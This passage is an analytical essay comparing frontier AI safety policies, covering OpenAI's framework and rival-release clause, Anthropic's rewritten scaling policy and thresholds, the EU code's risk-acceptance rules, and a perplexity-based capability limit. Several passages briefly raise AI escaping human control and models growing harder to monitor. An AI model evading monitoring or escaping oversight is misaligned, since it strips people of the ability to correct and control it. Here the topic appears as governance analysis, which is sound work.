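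Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, with oversight from a board committee. Outside evaluators have since gained a larger role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. Their reports may reveal a badly designed test or a weak safeguard, but access alone does not let them block a release.

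### Anthropic's two thresholds for one danger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, also treats dangers separately. It has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, a higher one for help with novel weapons, and another for automating AI research. The rewritten policy relies on Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of the company's models and its protections against them, and on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe planned improvements.

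In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's test results and safeguards, Anthropic treated the threshold for known weapons as reached and the threshold for novel weapons as not reached. Averaging the two judgments would make no sense, because the model needs safeguards against helping with known weapons whether or not it can help with novel ones.

To treat a threshold as reached is a weaker claim than to say that tests have proved it, and the difference involves a trade-off of its own. Suppose safeguards cost S, and they would prevent an expected loss of L if the model really is over the threshold. If the probability that it is over is q, the safeguards are worth having when

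q > S / L

If the loss is 50 times the cost of a precaution, a 2% chance of that loss is enough to justify the precaution. OpenAI used similar reasoning in August, when it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools as soon as it could not rule out Critical capability. It estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The formula also explains why a developer may accept weak evidence for applying a cheap filter but demand much stronger evidence before halting development. However, the developer estimates the chance, cost and loss itself, and it bears the full cost, while most of the loss would fall on other people.

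### When the decision depends on a rival

Anthropic's February policy no longer commits it to pause when safeguards are inadequate if it lacks a significant lead over competitors. Two models with the same test results and safeguards could therefore lead to different decisions because a competitor had caught up in the meantime.

The company's reason is that stopping alone may achieve little. Suppose a model adds h units of risk for every month it is available, a rival will release an equally dangerous one ℓ months from now, and a second such model adds no further risk. A developer that waits m months for better safeguards then prevents

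h × min(ℓ, m)

units of risk. With a lead of six months, a four-month pause prevents 4h. With no lead, it prevents nothing, and the developer loses customers and influence to a company that may be less careful.

Both assumptions favour continuing. A second dangerous model usually adds some risk, because it may reach new users or have weaknesses the first lacks. The rival's timetable may also depend on what the developer does. If two companies each continue because they expect the other to, neither pauses, even if both would prefer a joint pause. A public promise to stop can help break this pattern, but if it lapses when the race is close, it does not apply when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

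OpenAI's framework has a comparable clause. If a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that category. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the adjustment. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's, but a small margin would satisfy this last condition. If the rival's safeguards stopped 50% of attacks, stopping 51% would be enough, and only the condition on overall risk would then prevent a large reduction in OpenAI's requirements.

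Neither clause stops a company from being more careful than its rivals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. It also reports OpenAI's complaint that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other labs applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants common standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind.

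### The European code's rule for accepting risk

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI covers the same areas in its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for legal duties. A company may therefore have to assess manipulation under the code even if its own framework sets no threshold for persuasion.

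For each risk, a signatory defines acceptance criteria, normally as measurable tiers of capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It applies these criteria with a safety margin to allow for uncertain test results, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that may not work as planned. It may go ahead with development or release only if it finds all the risks acceptable. If one risk is unacceptable, acceptable results on the others can't offset it, and the signatory must add protections, restrict the model or keep it off the market, then assess the risk again.

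The code also asks whether the overall risk is acceptable, which a maximum cannot answer. Suppose a company accepts up to a 3% chance of disaster from each of the four risks, and its model has a 2% chance of each. Every risk passes. If the four are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%

A company that would accept no more than 5% in total should refuse to release the model, even though no category exceeds its limit. The percentages are invented, and the code prescribes none. Signatories write the criteria they apply, so the objection to OpenAI's undefined "sufficiently" also applies here, except that signatories must explain their criteria to the EU's AI Office.

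### A proposal for one general limit

According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also want shared standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level. They argue that even a well-aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. They favour measuring general capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations.

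Perplexity is itself a composite. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually come next in a text, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

which is a geometric mean, so equal proportional gains and losses cancel out, whatever the words are about. Lower is better. If one word in 10,000 in the test text concerns dangerous viruses, a model that becomes ten times better at predicting those words lowers its perplexity by only 0.02%. A slight improvement on novels and recipes could easily count for more.

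This may be tolerable for OpenAI's purpose. The company has found that models become harder to monitor as their capabilities grow, and it wants the criteria for passing the lowest limit to focus on whether people can still monitor them. A broad measure could suit that problem better than a virology test. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. A model could also stay under the general limit while becoming much more dangerous in one field, so developers would still need a separate threshold for each danger.
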